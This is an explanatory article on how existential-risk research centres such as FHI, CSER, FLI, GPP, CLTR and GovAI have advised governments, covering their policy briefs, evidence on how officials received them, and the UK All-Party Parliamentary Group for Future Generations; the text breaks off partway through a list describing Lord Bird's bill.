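# How existential-risk research centres have influenced governments and international bodies

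## The research centres and what they wanted from governments

Existential-risk research centres are university institutes, charities and think tanks that study how humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its prospects, and press governments to reduce the risk. The oldest opened in Oxford in 2005. Since about 2014, their staff have advised ministers, members of parliament, European Union officials and United Nations diplomats on engineered pandemics, nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and comparable dangers.

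The field is small. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review by two Cambridge researchers for the UN's disaster-risk office, found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk" in the Scopus database of academic literature up to 2024. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom accounted for nearly two thirds of them. These counts are crude, since much of the field's output appears as reports, online posts and shared documents that academic databases miss. But the field is geographically concentrated, as the review found no institution in Asia or Africa that works explicitly on the subject.

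### Six organisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. It grew to around 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The Faculty of Philosophy, which hosted FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. It blamed "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement, and Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy in stronger terms. Both accounts come from FHI's side of the dispute.

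The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is the Cambridge counterpart. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set it up in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015. Its *About us* page lists a full-time team of fourteen. CSER continues as one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023.

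The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based non-profit, held its launch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. Volunteers ran it at first, but it now has more than 20 full-time staff, according to its *About us* page. Unlike most university centres, FLI campaigns through open letters, short films and public positions on bills, and it makes grants to other groups.

The Global Priorities Project (GPP) was the shortest-lived of the six. FHI formed it in 2014 with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. GPP was one of the charity's five largely autonomous teams until 2016, when the charity merged four of them under one management and split GPP's policy work from its theoretical research (MacAskill 2016, *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*). FHI took over part of the project,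 according to the charity's *About CEA*.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in Whitehall, London's government district, was operating by 2021. Its founders wanted to give civil servants practical proposals and what they call "extra hands". One of them, Sophie Dannreuther, had already worked across seven government departments, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's staff profile, *Sophie Dannreuther*. CLTR now concentrates on biological threats and AI.

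The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside FHI in 2018, as the successor to smaller groups at Oxford and Yale. It left the University of Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, and moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, in permanent and visiting posts, which makes it as large as FHI was at its height.

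Several of these organisations have founders, staff or funders in common. Tallinn was one of FLI's five founders and one of CSER's three. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director. Open Philanthropy, a large US foundation, funded both FHI and GovAI. *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how the UK could withstand extreme risks, had eleven authors. CLTR published it, Sandberg counts it among FHI's policy outputs, and CSER lists it on its website. Adding up the successes each organisation reports would therefore count some of them two or three times.

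### Existential, global catastrophic and extreme risk

In 2002, Bostrom gave the first widely used definition of existential risk, as a risk where a bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second condition, a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if most people lived through its arrival.

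A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale. Sundaram and Mani give a common threshold as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. They count every existential risk as a global catastrophic risk, but say most global catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild. They also say that neither term has a generally agreed definition. FLI, for instance, has used one under which a disaster is existential if the survivors could not get back to current living standards. A disaster that left the world permanently poorer but otherwise tolerable would count as existential under that definition.

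"Extreme risk" is the vaguest of the three terms and the one UK officials use most readily. In UK reports it covers unlikely risks with very high impact, including catastrophic and existential ones. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* describes extreme risks as "high impact threats with global reach" and sets no minimum number of deaths.

Pandemics show how the three terms differ. Covid-19 killed well under one per cent of the world's people. CLTR treats it as a demonstration of what an extreme risk can do, but it fell far short of the ten per cent test for a global catastrophe. A virus that killed a tenth of humanity would meet that test, but it would not be existential if societies recovered. A pandemic is existential only if it kills everyone, or leaves so few people, in such a bad state, that civilisation never recovers. The choice of term also matters in practice, because a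 minister can agree to plan for extreme risks without taking a view on the value of the distant future. That is harder when the discussion is about humanity's long-term potential.

### Why governments might neglect these risks

Staff at the centres argue that governments underspend on such risks for structural reasons that better intentions alone would not fix. One is that safety from a worldwide disaster is a global public good, which benefits everyone once anyone supplies it, including those who paid nothing. The UK has less than one per cent of the world's population, so if it paid for a programme that stopped a deadly pandemic, more than 99 per cent of the lives saved might be foreign. A finance ministry that counted only domestic benefits would leave out most of the programme's value. Other governments face the same calculation, so each has some reason to wait for others to pay.

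The same problem arises across generations. Most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival do not exist yet. They cannot vote or lobby, and a politician who spends money on their behalf has less to spend on things that present voters would notice. This part of the argument appeals most to longtermists, who give great moral weight to improving the far future.

The third reason is a lack of evidence. Governments can budget for floods because they have records of how often floods happen and what they cost. Nobody has such a record for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, and nobody could have one for human extinction, because people can only observe histories in which humans survived. FHI researchers called the resulting bias "anthropic shadow". Sandberg also describes a related problem that he studied with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand. Suppose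 a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. The possibility of a mistake then matters far more than the calculated figure, which offers little reassurance.

A low official estimate offers little reassurance, but the centres' own estimates also rest on judgement, and a budget official can fairly ask why an unmeasurable risk should take money from a measurable one. The argument about votes is also weak, because a disaster with a serious chance of happening in the next few decades threatens people who vote now. Governments would therefore have reason to act even if they gave future generations no weight. CLTR argues roughly this. It speaks of risks "within our lifetimes", compares resilience to an insurance policy and says that small, inexpensive changes would help. It also gives a more ordinary explanation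 for the neglect, which is that ministers keep putting off long-term problems to deal with urgent political business.

The remedy depends on how far each explanation is right. If the problem is mainly a lack of attention, one government can do a good deal by giving someone the job of thinking about these risks. If it is mainly the incentive to leave the cost to other countries, a new official in London will not solve it, and governments will need agreements with one another. The centres asked for both. The neglect is not total. Sundaram and Mani point to the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires officials to assess such risks and account for them in national disaster planning.

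### What the centres asked for

Their requests came in five broad kinds:

- Better risk assessment, with longer time horizons and room for disasters that have no precedent. In the UK the main targets were the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential ranking of risks to the country, and the National Risk Register, the public document drawn from it.
- A responsible official, so that a risk which cuts across departments has somebody to answer for it.
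- Research money, for the risks themselves and for ways to prevent or survive them.
- Controls on dangerous technology, above all AI, biotechnology and weapons.
- International bodies and agreements, for the parts of the problem that no country can handle alone.

The organisations gave these very different weights. CLTR concentrated on workable changes inside the UK government. FLI went furthest on controls. In March 2023 it called for a pause on training AI systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) argues for replacing AI companies' voluntary promises with binding rules, and for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. FLI also paid for six studies of possible global institutions for advanced AI, ranging from a shared laboratory (a "CERN for AI") to a global agency. Some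 of these demands are much harder for a government to meet than others. Using a longer time horizon in a risk assessment takes some staff time, whereas a binding limit on AI development sets a government against some of the richest companies in the world. Success with the first kind of request therefore did not show that a centre could succeed with the second.

The centres reached officials by writing policy briefs and giving evidence to select committees, the formal committees of one House of the UK Parliament whose reports the government must answer. They also helped to run an all-party parliamentary group, an informal group of MPs and peers with no formal powers. Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom the UK Parliament invited to present, and says that Dafoe addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Others joined expert groups. Markus Anderljung of GovAI,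 for example, was a vice-chair in drawing up the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. FLI sent people to treaty conferences. Some staff took permanent jobs in government, and others went on temporary secondment. GovAI has lent researchers to the UK's technology department and to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

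### From attention to lasting practice

There are four steps between a research centre being invited to speak and the world becoming safer. First, officials pay attention, for example by reading a brief or asking for a meeting. Next, somebody with authority makes a commitment, such as a line in a strategy or a signature on a declaration. The commitment may then lead to an institution, a spending line or a law. Finally, officials have to put it into practice and keep it up after the minister who announced it has left the post.

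Work can stop at any of these points. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reports that European, Asian and American governments have sought its expertise, which is evidence of attention. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 states and the EU made a commitment by signing a declaration on cooperation over AI safety. FLI supported California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. The bill had broad public backing, but the governor vetoed it, so it never became law. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect over several years, and it does not reach the last step until they apply.

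Agenda-setting means getting officials to treat an issue as needing attention, without yet changing any decision. Policy change means a change in law, spending, institutions or official practice. A speech that mentions human extinction is agenda-setting, however senior the speaker. Agenda-setting can still matter a great deal, since officials seldom legislate on a subject they consider absurd, but its effects are harder to trace and easier to exaggerate.

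Attribution is the share of the outside work behind a policy change that was done by one organisation. Counterfactual influence is the likelihood that the change would not have happened without that organisation. FLI's leaders write in the Future of Life Institute report that they "helped shape" the AI Act. Testing this claim for attribution would mean comparing FLI's work with that of the companies, academics, consumer groups and other campaigners who also pressed the EU's institutions, while testing it for counterfactual influence would mean asking what the Act would have contained without FLI's involvement.

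Attribution and counterfactual influence can differ widely. If a group does nine tenths of the outside work on a clause that officials had an 80 per cent chance of adopting anyway, its attribution is 90 per cent but its counterfactual influence is only 20 per cent. The reverse also happens, when a group saves a clause with one well-timed conversation after others have worked on it for years. If two organisations each did enough to secure a change alone, neither was necessary, so each has a counterfactual influence of zero even though together they did all the work. This may have happened among centres that shared staff, authors and arguments, so for some changes it makes more sense to ask what the centres added as a group.

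Most of the claims of success come from the organisations that would benefit from them. Sandberg acknowledges that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor. Outside events also make the centres' influence harder to judge. Sandberg writes that the pandemic made decision-makers far more aware of global risks, and Sundaram and Mani link the growth of official interest to Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. A UK risk policy that changed in 2021 or 2022 might have changed in much the same way without any advice from the centres.

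## Policy briefs and how officials received them

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers from Oxford and Cambridge wrote four main documents advising governments. A UK government office published one, a Swedish foundation published another, and Finland's foreign ministry paid for a third. The earliest lists no outside client. Owen Cotton-Barratt of GPP, a short-lived Oxford policy group, was an author of three.

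### Two papers from 2014

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) came out in September of that year. Its seven authors included Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and, from CSER, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They warned about four technologies:

- synthetic biology, which could let people design new germs
- geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate
- distributed manufacturing, which could let people make weapons without a factory
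- AI that can think and plan across every field humans can

The paper compared the new technologies with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are rare enough for governments to control. The paper predicted that the new technologies would need nothing so scarce, so small states and perhaps terrorist groups could use them. It also noted that Hiroshima was bombed only six years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt, and concluded that a government that waited for a breakthrough might respond too late. It added lobbying to the centres' usual explanations for official neglect. The costs of regulation fall on a few industries, which have strong reasons to fight it, while each citizen gains only a little and nobody notices a disaster that was prevented.

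The paper also estimated the expected loss in dollars. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent, all future output has a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. The paper assumed a 10 per cent chance of a technological catastrophe over the century, or about 0.1 per cent a year, and that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that value, or about $200 trillion. The expected loss is then about $200 billion a year.

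The 10 per cent is the weakest number because it comes from a poll of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were likely to take the subject more seriously than most experts. The $200 billion is also the value of removing the entire risk worldwide. A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for one vaccine programme would need to know how much of the risk that programme removes, which the calculation does not estimate.

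Among other things, the brief recommended that governments include unprecedented technological risks in their risk registers, with suitably long timescales. It also called for an independent review of these risks, modelled on the Stern Review, the UK government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Another recommendation was to legally require companies that make DNA to order to screen every order for toxicity and infectivity, check who their customers were and keep records. Screening software was already on sale, so the obstacle was political rather than technical.

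Two of the seven authors, Beckstead and Ord, made the case again in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), a chapter of evidence for the annual report of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises UK ministers on science. The Government Office for Science compiled the volume from contributions that academics and businesspeople gave freely, and added a notice that their views did not represent the policy of any government.

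Beckstead and Ord began by arguing that natural disasters are unlikely to cause human extinction soon. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of causing extinction in each century, the probability of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/500)<sup>2,000</sup>, or just under 2 per cent. *Homo erectus* lasted about 18,000 centuries, which by the same reasoning suggests a risk below 1 in 5,000 per century. (Beckstead and Ord put this second survival probability under 2 per cent too. It is closer to 2.7 per cent, but the difference does not affect their argument.) Nuclear weapons have no such reassuring record, and President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Beckstead and Ord concluded that governments should worry mainly about risks that people create.

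The chapter shares much of its wording with the brief but is more cautious. The brief says experts widely recognise the dangers as significant, while the chapter says they recognise "potential low-probability high-impact events". The difference is greatest on AI. The brief reports, without a caveat, that leading AI researchers saw a 7 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. The chapter gives a similar figure, 8 per cent, but adds four reasons not to take it at face value, including that only 29 of the 100 researchers surveyed had replied and that building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. Beckstead and Ord also described a 2009 panel of about 20 leading AI researchers who mostly doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines. They criticised the panel for giving no reasons, and concluded only that nobody could rule the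 risk out.

Their requests were milder as well. They asked the government to consider existential risks, including long-term risks from AI, when it scanned for future threats and assessed uncertain ones. On biotechnology, they asked for policy research, intelligence on misuse and rules that could adapt as the science changed. They left out the $200 billion and the duty on DNA companies. A department could accept nearly all of this without a new law or much money, which probably made the chapter easier to publish. Such mild requests also make any effect hard to detect, since a government that already scanned for future threats could say it was complying.

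The chapter's publication is the clearest official use of the 2014 work. The adviser's office put the possibility of human extinction before policymakers and legislators, two of the groups it named as its intended readers. This brought the issue to their attention, but the notice about government policy made clear that it did not commit the government to anything. The centres were still pressing the UK to plan for extreme risks in 2021, when they published *Future Proof*.

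### Reports for an international audience

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, addressed the world's governments, although it was written for a private client, the Sweden-based Global Challenges Foundation. The foundation published the report with GPP, which supplied four of the five authors. The report extended the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of the world's population, to include events that would "have a comparable impact", a phrase ScienceAlert quoted in its coverage. This allowed it to cover nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics alongside newer technologies.

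GPP's director, Sebastian Farquhar, set out the main recommendations in HuffPost on the day of publication. He wrote that nuclear states should keep cutting their stockpiles to limit the damage a war could do, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) and national governments should plan for especially bad pandemics. He added that rich countries could ban new coal-fired power stations that do not capture their carbon. Larger organisations were already campaigning on nuclear weapons and coal, so a later change of policy on either would be weak evidence of GPP's influence.

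Farquhar also wrote that if the Stern Review was right to use an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a person is five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. But Stern's team had assumed that risk in order to decide how much weight to give to the welfare of future people, so Farquhar was comparing an assumption with a death rate taken from accident records. An official who checked the comparison might well have trusted the rest of the argument less.

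Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs funded the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017). In the acknowledgements, GPP thanks the ministry for its support and advice, and for the funding "which made this project possible". The project held its three workshops at Oxford University and at the ministry in Helsinki. GPP holds the copyright, and the six named authors are Farquhar, John Halstead, Cotton-Barratt, Stefan Schubert, Haydn Belfield and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. GPP never describes the ministry as having commissioned the report. The Future of Humanity Institute, which later posted it on its website, also thanked the ministry only for its support.

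The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, its submission about CSER to the UK's 2021 research assessment, instead credits the centre with inspiring the Finnish government to commission the report. Its evidence is a testimonial from an unnamed professor of international relations at Tampere University. CSER did contribute to the work. Its researchers joined FHI's for a brainstorming session in June 2016, GPP thanked several people connected with the centre, and Belfield had a post there from January 2017. Someone at CSER may also have interested a Finnish official, who then paid a group at Oxford. But the report itself establishes only that Finland provided funding, advice and hosting, and that GPP's team wrote it.

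GPP explained its method in unusual detail. The team collected 107 proposals from its own discussions and from experts, then removed duplicates, vague ideas and ideas that only one actor could pursue. Each member scored the rest for difficulty, value and the resources already going to them. The team kept the 15 highest-scoring proposals and added two to represent neglected categories. After closer study it cut the 17 to six, and three of those became the final recommendations. A call for much more research money reached the last six, but the team dropped it after feedback at a workshop. Finland's foreign ministry had paid for the report, but removing ideas that only one actor could pursue left little that Finland could do alone. None of the final three recommendations was specific to AI, although the report's overview of risks included it.

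The first recommendation concerned solar radiation management, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. GPP expected governments to face growing pressure to use it, since they had no other quick and cheap way to lower temperatures. But if a country started and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise rapidly. GPP asked diplomats to raise awareness of the problem and work towards rules for research. It took no position on rules for using the technology, because experts disagreed about whether it was too early to set any. It also acknowledged the objection that even discussing the technology might weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions.

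The next topic was international plans and exercises for an engineered pandemic. GPP found that most existing plans dealt with natural outbreaks and covered one country or region. Plans for deliberate attacks tended to assume known diseases such as plague and smallpox, without the new properties that an engineer might add. GPP suggested starting with a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through what they would do at each point in an imaginary outbreak. This would reveal where they lacked expertise, prior agreements or ways to communicate.

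GPP had a precedent for an exercise changing policy. In 2002 the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen, partly because an exercise had shown how poorly prepared the country was. The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn also contributed a good deal to the decision. GPP recognised that countries that plan together have to reveal what their defences can do, which may limit thorough planning to close allies.

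The last recommendation was to build international attention to existential risk. GPP's suggestions included a UN General Assembly resolution, training for diplomats, representatives for future generations and a UN office for existential risk. The authors had already taught a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. They expected progress to be slow. The protocol banning blinding laser weapons, a modest change to the laws of war, took 12 years to come into force after a government first raised the subject. They also conceded that all their suggestions could succeed "and yet lead to no tangible results", and that too many reports go unused.

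### What became of two recommendations

The independent review that the Future of Humanity Institute brief proposed in 2014 now has partial counterparts. The UK government later set up an independent review under Partha Dasgupta, the Cambridge economist who chaired CSER, but it covered the economics of biodiversity. The *International AI Safety Report* is a closer match. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley Park AI summit in 2023, and an independent panel of scientists published the first full edition in January 2025. It covers only AI, one of the brief's four technologies, and makes no policy recommendations, whereas the brief proposed a review that would.

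The Global Priorities Project (GPP) thought that its proposed UN office might begin as a small team inside an existing body, and named the UN's disaster-risk office as one possible home. It noted that the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk, did not discuss existential risks. Eight years later, Sundaram and Mani wrote their review of existential and global catastrophic risk for that same office. The review shows that the office took an interest in the subject, though it fell short of the permanent team GPP had in mind. By then, Covid-19 had also given a disaster agency its own reasons to think about worldwide catastrophes.

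### How policymakers respond to talk of catastrophe

The briefs were based on assumptions about how officials think. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, studied how officials and others in policy work think by interviewing 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. Others worked for campaign groups, research bodies or companies. All had roles that covered AI or biotechnology, though not all dealt directly with catastrophic threats. In interviews of 30 to 80 minutes, the two Warwick University researchers asked about dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them and what stood in the way. They then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

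Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and snowball sampling, in which participants refer researchers to other participants. This gave them access to some very senior people, but it probably favoured those who already knew researchers in the field or thought the subject worth their time. With 16 anonymous interviewees, the study cannot establish what proportion of officials holds a given view, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that it does. They also did not set out to test how officials had received any particular brief. The interviews are best used as evidence of the kinds of reaction that existed.

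The first theme was scepticism about existing arrangements. A UN official who worked on health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". In late 2019 a government adviser had predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened, much as the United States changed its approach to terrorism after September 2001. The centres therefore had little need to persuade these people that governments were unprepared. But several of the officials turned quickly from distant threats to the next practical step, and found sweeping judgements about the whole system of little use.

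Nathan and Hyams called the second theme realism. Interviewees described states that put their own citizens first and agencies that competed for budgets. One blamed a shortage of time, comparing lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Some doubted that grand designs would survive turf battles. No interviewee brought up commissioners for future generations or similar bodies unprompted, although the 2014 brief and the 2017 report had both recommended some form of representation for future people. This may reflect what the researchers asked, but it suggests the idea was more prominent in Oxford and Cambridge than among these officials.

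The interviewees were more hopeful about the third theme, influence. They thought one person could make a difference, particularly before politicians had taken sides. One had read theoretical work on the dangers of highly capable AI and taken the argument to decision-makers, as a policy brief is supposed to do. Another explained why such arguments fail. A health official who asks the Treasury for money for "preparedness" will have to say what the term means and what the return will be. Finance officials have no standard definition to work from, and a global figure such as $200 billion a year does not answer either question.

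Interviewees concerned about wording also disagreed about whether to avoid the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or make it respectable. One said that it scared senior leaders and would strike officials who work on risk as "too far out", and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds like something a risk department already does. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped to use the phrase with a four-star general within three to five years and "not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper". Both evidently thought that the phrase put senior people off at the time.

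Nathan and Hyams saw a case both for using familiar terms and for using the phrase "existential risk". Familiar terms might work better inside government, where a risk often gets overlooked because nobody has time for it. The starker phrase might help to build public support for changes that powerful interests would resist. The briefs had taken both approaches. Beckstead and Ord used "existential risk" in the title of their chapter, but asked officials to deal with it through the assessments they already made.

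The fourth theme was governance outside government. Some interviewees put more hope in codes of conduct, research funders, investors and scientists' own standards than in ministries. Others doubted that researchers would police themselves well. One warned that a company might move to another country to avoid strict rules, and one said that many scientists "don't want to be bothered" with public concern about their work.

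The most concrete case of influence in the study came from an interviewee who works to persuade legislators. He said he had convinced a senior congressional staffer that some aspects of global catastrophic risk deserved more attention, although the member of Congress neither cared about these issues nor understood them. He then helped the staffer change a few words in a directive so that a significant amount of money would go to ethics research on the subject. This is one person's account of his own success, and Nathan and Hyams do not identify the directive or the sum. Nothing in the account connects the change to any of the centres.

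## Running a parliamentary group for future generations

In October 2017 students at Cambridge, with support from CSER, brought together MPs and peers to form the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. The group gave researchers regular contact with people who could speak in debates, question ministers and introduce bills, whereas with a policy brief they had to hope that an official would take it up. Within four years the group had more than 100 members, two of whom had introduced bills on future generations. It lapsed in March 2024, after its only member of staff had to go abroad for a family emergency.

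### What such a group can do

An APPG can hold meetings in Parliament, invite speakers, run an inquiry and publish its findings. It cannot summon witnesses or amend a bill, and the government does not have to respond to its reports. To register one, MPs and peers elect officers at an inaugural meeting and apply to Parliament's standards commissioner within 28 days. They must do this again in every new parliament, according to a health group's registration form on Policy Connect's website (2024).

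Parliament gives these groups no money, so many of the more active ones rely on charities or companies, as Brian and Hilton, two of the group's staff, explain in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (2021). The outside money usually pays for a secretariat, which books speakers, writes briefings and keeps the list of members. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026), which compares two editions of the official register, gives many examples. Two campaign groups, River Action and Surfers Against Sewage, pay a consultancy to serve the APPG on water pollution, and the register lists the value of a year of that work as £37,501 to £39,000. Two airport companies and IATA, the airlines' trade body, helped pay for the aviation group's secretariat in the year to September 2026.

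Whoever supplies a group's secretariat can also influence what the group discusses. The APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat* stated that the agenda was set "by our Parliamentary members and by ourselves". This influence makes the arrangement attractive to a research centre, but the drawback is that little happens in a group when nobody is doing the secretariat's work.

### From a student paper to a group in Parliament

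The idea came from a paper by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, a student group that CSER had helped to start in 2016. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024), the book version of the paper, examines how other countries gave future people some representation. It assesses each institution mainly by its effect on decisions and public discussion and by how long it lasted.

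The institutions with the strongest powers had not lasted. Hungary created a commissioner for future generations in 2008 who pursued more than 200 substantive legal cases a year and could call for a halt to activities that damaged the environment. A new government cut the office's powers and budget within about four years. Israel gave its commission a five-year mandate in 2001 and never appointed a second commissioner. Finland's Committee for the Future, a 17-member parliamentary committee created in 1993, had survived longest. It had little formal power, but the government tended to adopt its responses to official reports on the country's future. Jones and her co-authors thought it had enough power to make a difference without provoking a serious challenge.

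For the UK, they recommended an APPG first and a select committee later, once the idea had political momentum. They also wanted the explanatory note to every government bill to describe the bill's long-term risks. FDSD, a British foundation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, noted in 2018 that the APPG was the first of seven recommendations. It was also the one students could act on themselves, since it needed no legislation or ministerial decision.

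Another reason CSER gave for the choice was that an APPG had direct access to political decision-making while staying independent of the government. The centre hoped for better discussions about "future generations, and hence existential risk". The group's name avoided the kind of language that some of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought would frighten senior officials. In an article about the launch, the students wrote more directly that the group would concentrate on "extreme technological risks".

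Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, became the group's first chair. The other officers were the MPs Bambos Charalambous and Cheryl Gillan and CSER's co-founder Martin Rees, who sits in the House of Lords. At the inaugural meeting, Simon Beard, a CSER researcher, spoke about how hard it is to regulate technologies such as AI before anyone knows what they will be able to do. The group launched publicly on 22 January 2018, by which time CSER counted 18 MPs and peers as members. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, also a peer, supported the group and spoke about duties to future generations, according to the Intergenerational Foundation's *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (2018).

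Accounts of who founded the group differ. In 2017 CSER presented it as the first body of its kind founded by parliamentarians, but the launch notice a few months later credited the students. The APPG for Future Generations' own call for evidence, *Inquiry into Long-Termism Into Policymaking*, names CSER as the founder. Only MPs and peers could formally create an APPG, but the students proposed it and then ran its secretariat, while CSER gave them a base and contacts. CSER did contribute, but saying it "established" the group overstates its role.

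### Money, members and events

Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over. Hilton had spent five years as a civil servant, partly at the Treasury, and had founded Effective Altruism London. Baylon had worked on cyber security at Chatham House, the foreign-policy institute. Hilton, writing under his forum name, weeatquince (2025), recalls in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* that they started with about £30,000. They hired Natasha Brian as a third, junior member of staff in spring 2020.

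From June 2020 to June 2021 the group cost about £63,500 and had the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. That cost was close to the £57,001 to £58,500 that the register lists for a year's secretariat for the sustainable finance group. The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grant-makers interested in humanity's long-term survival. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $250,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, had given more than $60,000.

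The group's membership rose from 23 in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021 and 108 that June. It included 38 Labour members, 29 Conservatives and 19 crossbenchers (peers without a party). Joining such a group commits an MP to very little, so a better measure of its strength than total membership is the seven MPs and at least four peers whom Brian and Hilton counted as willing to champion the subject actively. The median event drew 13 parliamentarians.

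The secretariat held 13 events in those 13 months, all online because of the pandemic. It also wrote material for members, including part of a speech that Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP and one of the group's vice-chairs, gave in the Commons in May 2021. She said that after every general election the government should publish a national risk assessment looking 25 years ahead. One of the secretariat's targets was to quadruple use of the phrase "future generations" in Parliament from its 2013 level, and by mid-2021 use had reached 3.6 times that level. Brian and Hilton credit their briefings with only part of the rise. Even that part is weak evidence that MPs' thinking changed, since an MP can repeat a phrase from a briefing without being persuaded by it.

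The cross-party APPG was clearly trying to change policy. Its targets included getting the government to adopt its policies, and Brian and Hilton estimate that staff spent 35 per cent of their time on campaigns and 25 per cent on research. They insist that it was not a lobby group, because it gave non-partisan support to any parliamentarian who cared about the future.

### The risk report and the unfinished inquiry

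In February 2021 the group launched a paper by Hilton and Baylon on what the UK could learn from Covid-19 about preparing for the next disaster. They drew on evidence from current and former civil servants, including some from the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and Public Health England. They criticised the government for relying on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which leave out the most extreme versions of a risk, and for not looking far enough ahead. A Conservative MP and a Labour MP each wrote a foreword.

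Nine MPs, including a minister, attended the paper's launch, along with 14 peers and nine civil servants and parliamentary staff. A month later the government promised to review how it assessed risks. The secretariat had also played a part in creating a House of Lords committee on risk the year before. But the paper was as much CSER's work as the group's, because Hilton and Baylon wrote it as research affiliates of the centre, with a separate grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

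The group's largest research project was an inquiry into long-term thinking in policymaking. It examined why governments plan badly for the long term, where they had planned well and how they could improve. Its unusually senior witnesses included former heads of the civil service, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a former ambassador to NATO and the Nobel prize-winning economist Angus Deaton. The secretariat meant to publish in early 2021 but extended the inquiry to hear more speakers.

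The inquiry had still not published anything in December 2025. Hilton said the near-final draft had very good content but had become dated and needed rewriting, which Baylon planned to do within a few months. The secretariat had hoped to get press coverage of the findings, meet the Cabinet Office to discuss them and persuade the government to adopt at least one idea. In 2021 it marked all three as not done because the inquiry was unfinished. The witnesses may have learned something from one another, and the interviews fed into the risk paper, but officials never received the inquiry's recommendations. A select committee would have had clerks to finish the report, and the government would have been obliged to respond.

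### Lord Bird's bill

The group's main campaign at Westminster was for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. John Bird, the peer who co-founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell, led the campaign and became co-chair of the APPG. A House of Lords Library summary, quoted in a comment on Brian and Hilton's report, lists what the original bill would have done:

- set national wellbeing goals, with indicators of progress on which the government had to report
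- require an assessment of the effect on future generations for every proposed change in spending, tax or policy
- create a future generations commissioner for the UK and a joint committee of both Houses
- make certain companies report how their activities affected the goals

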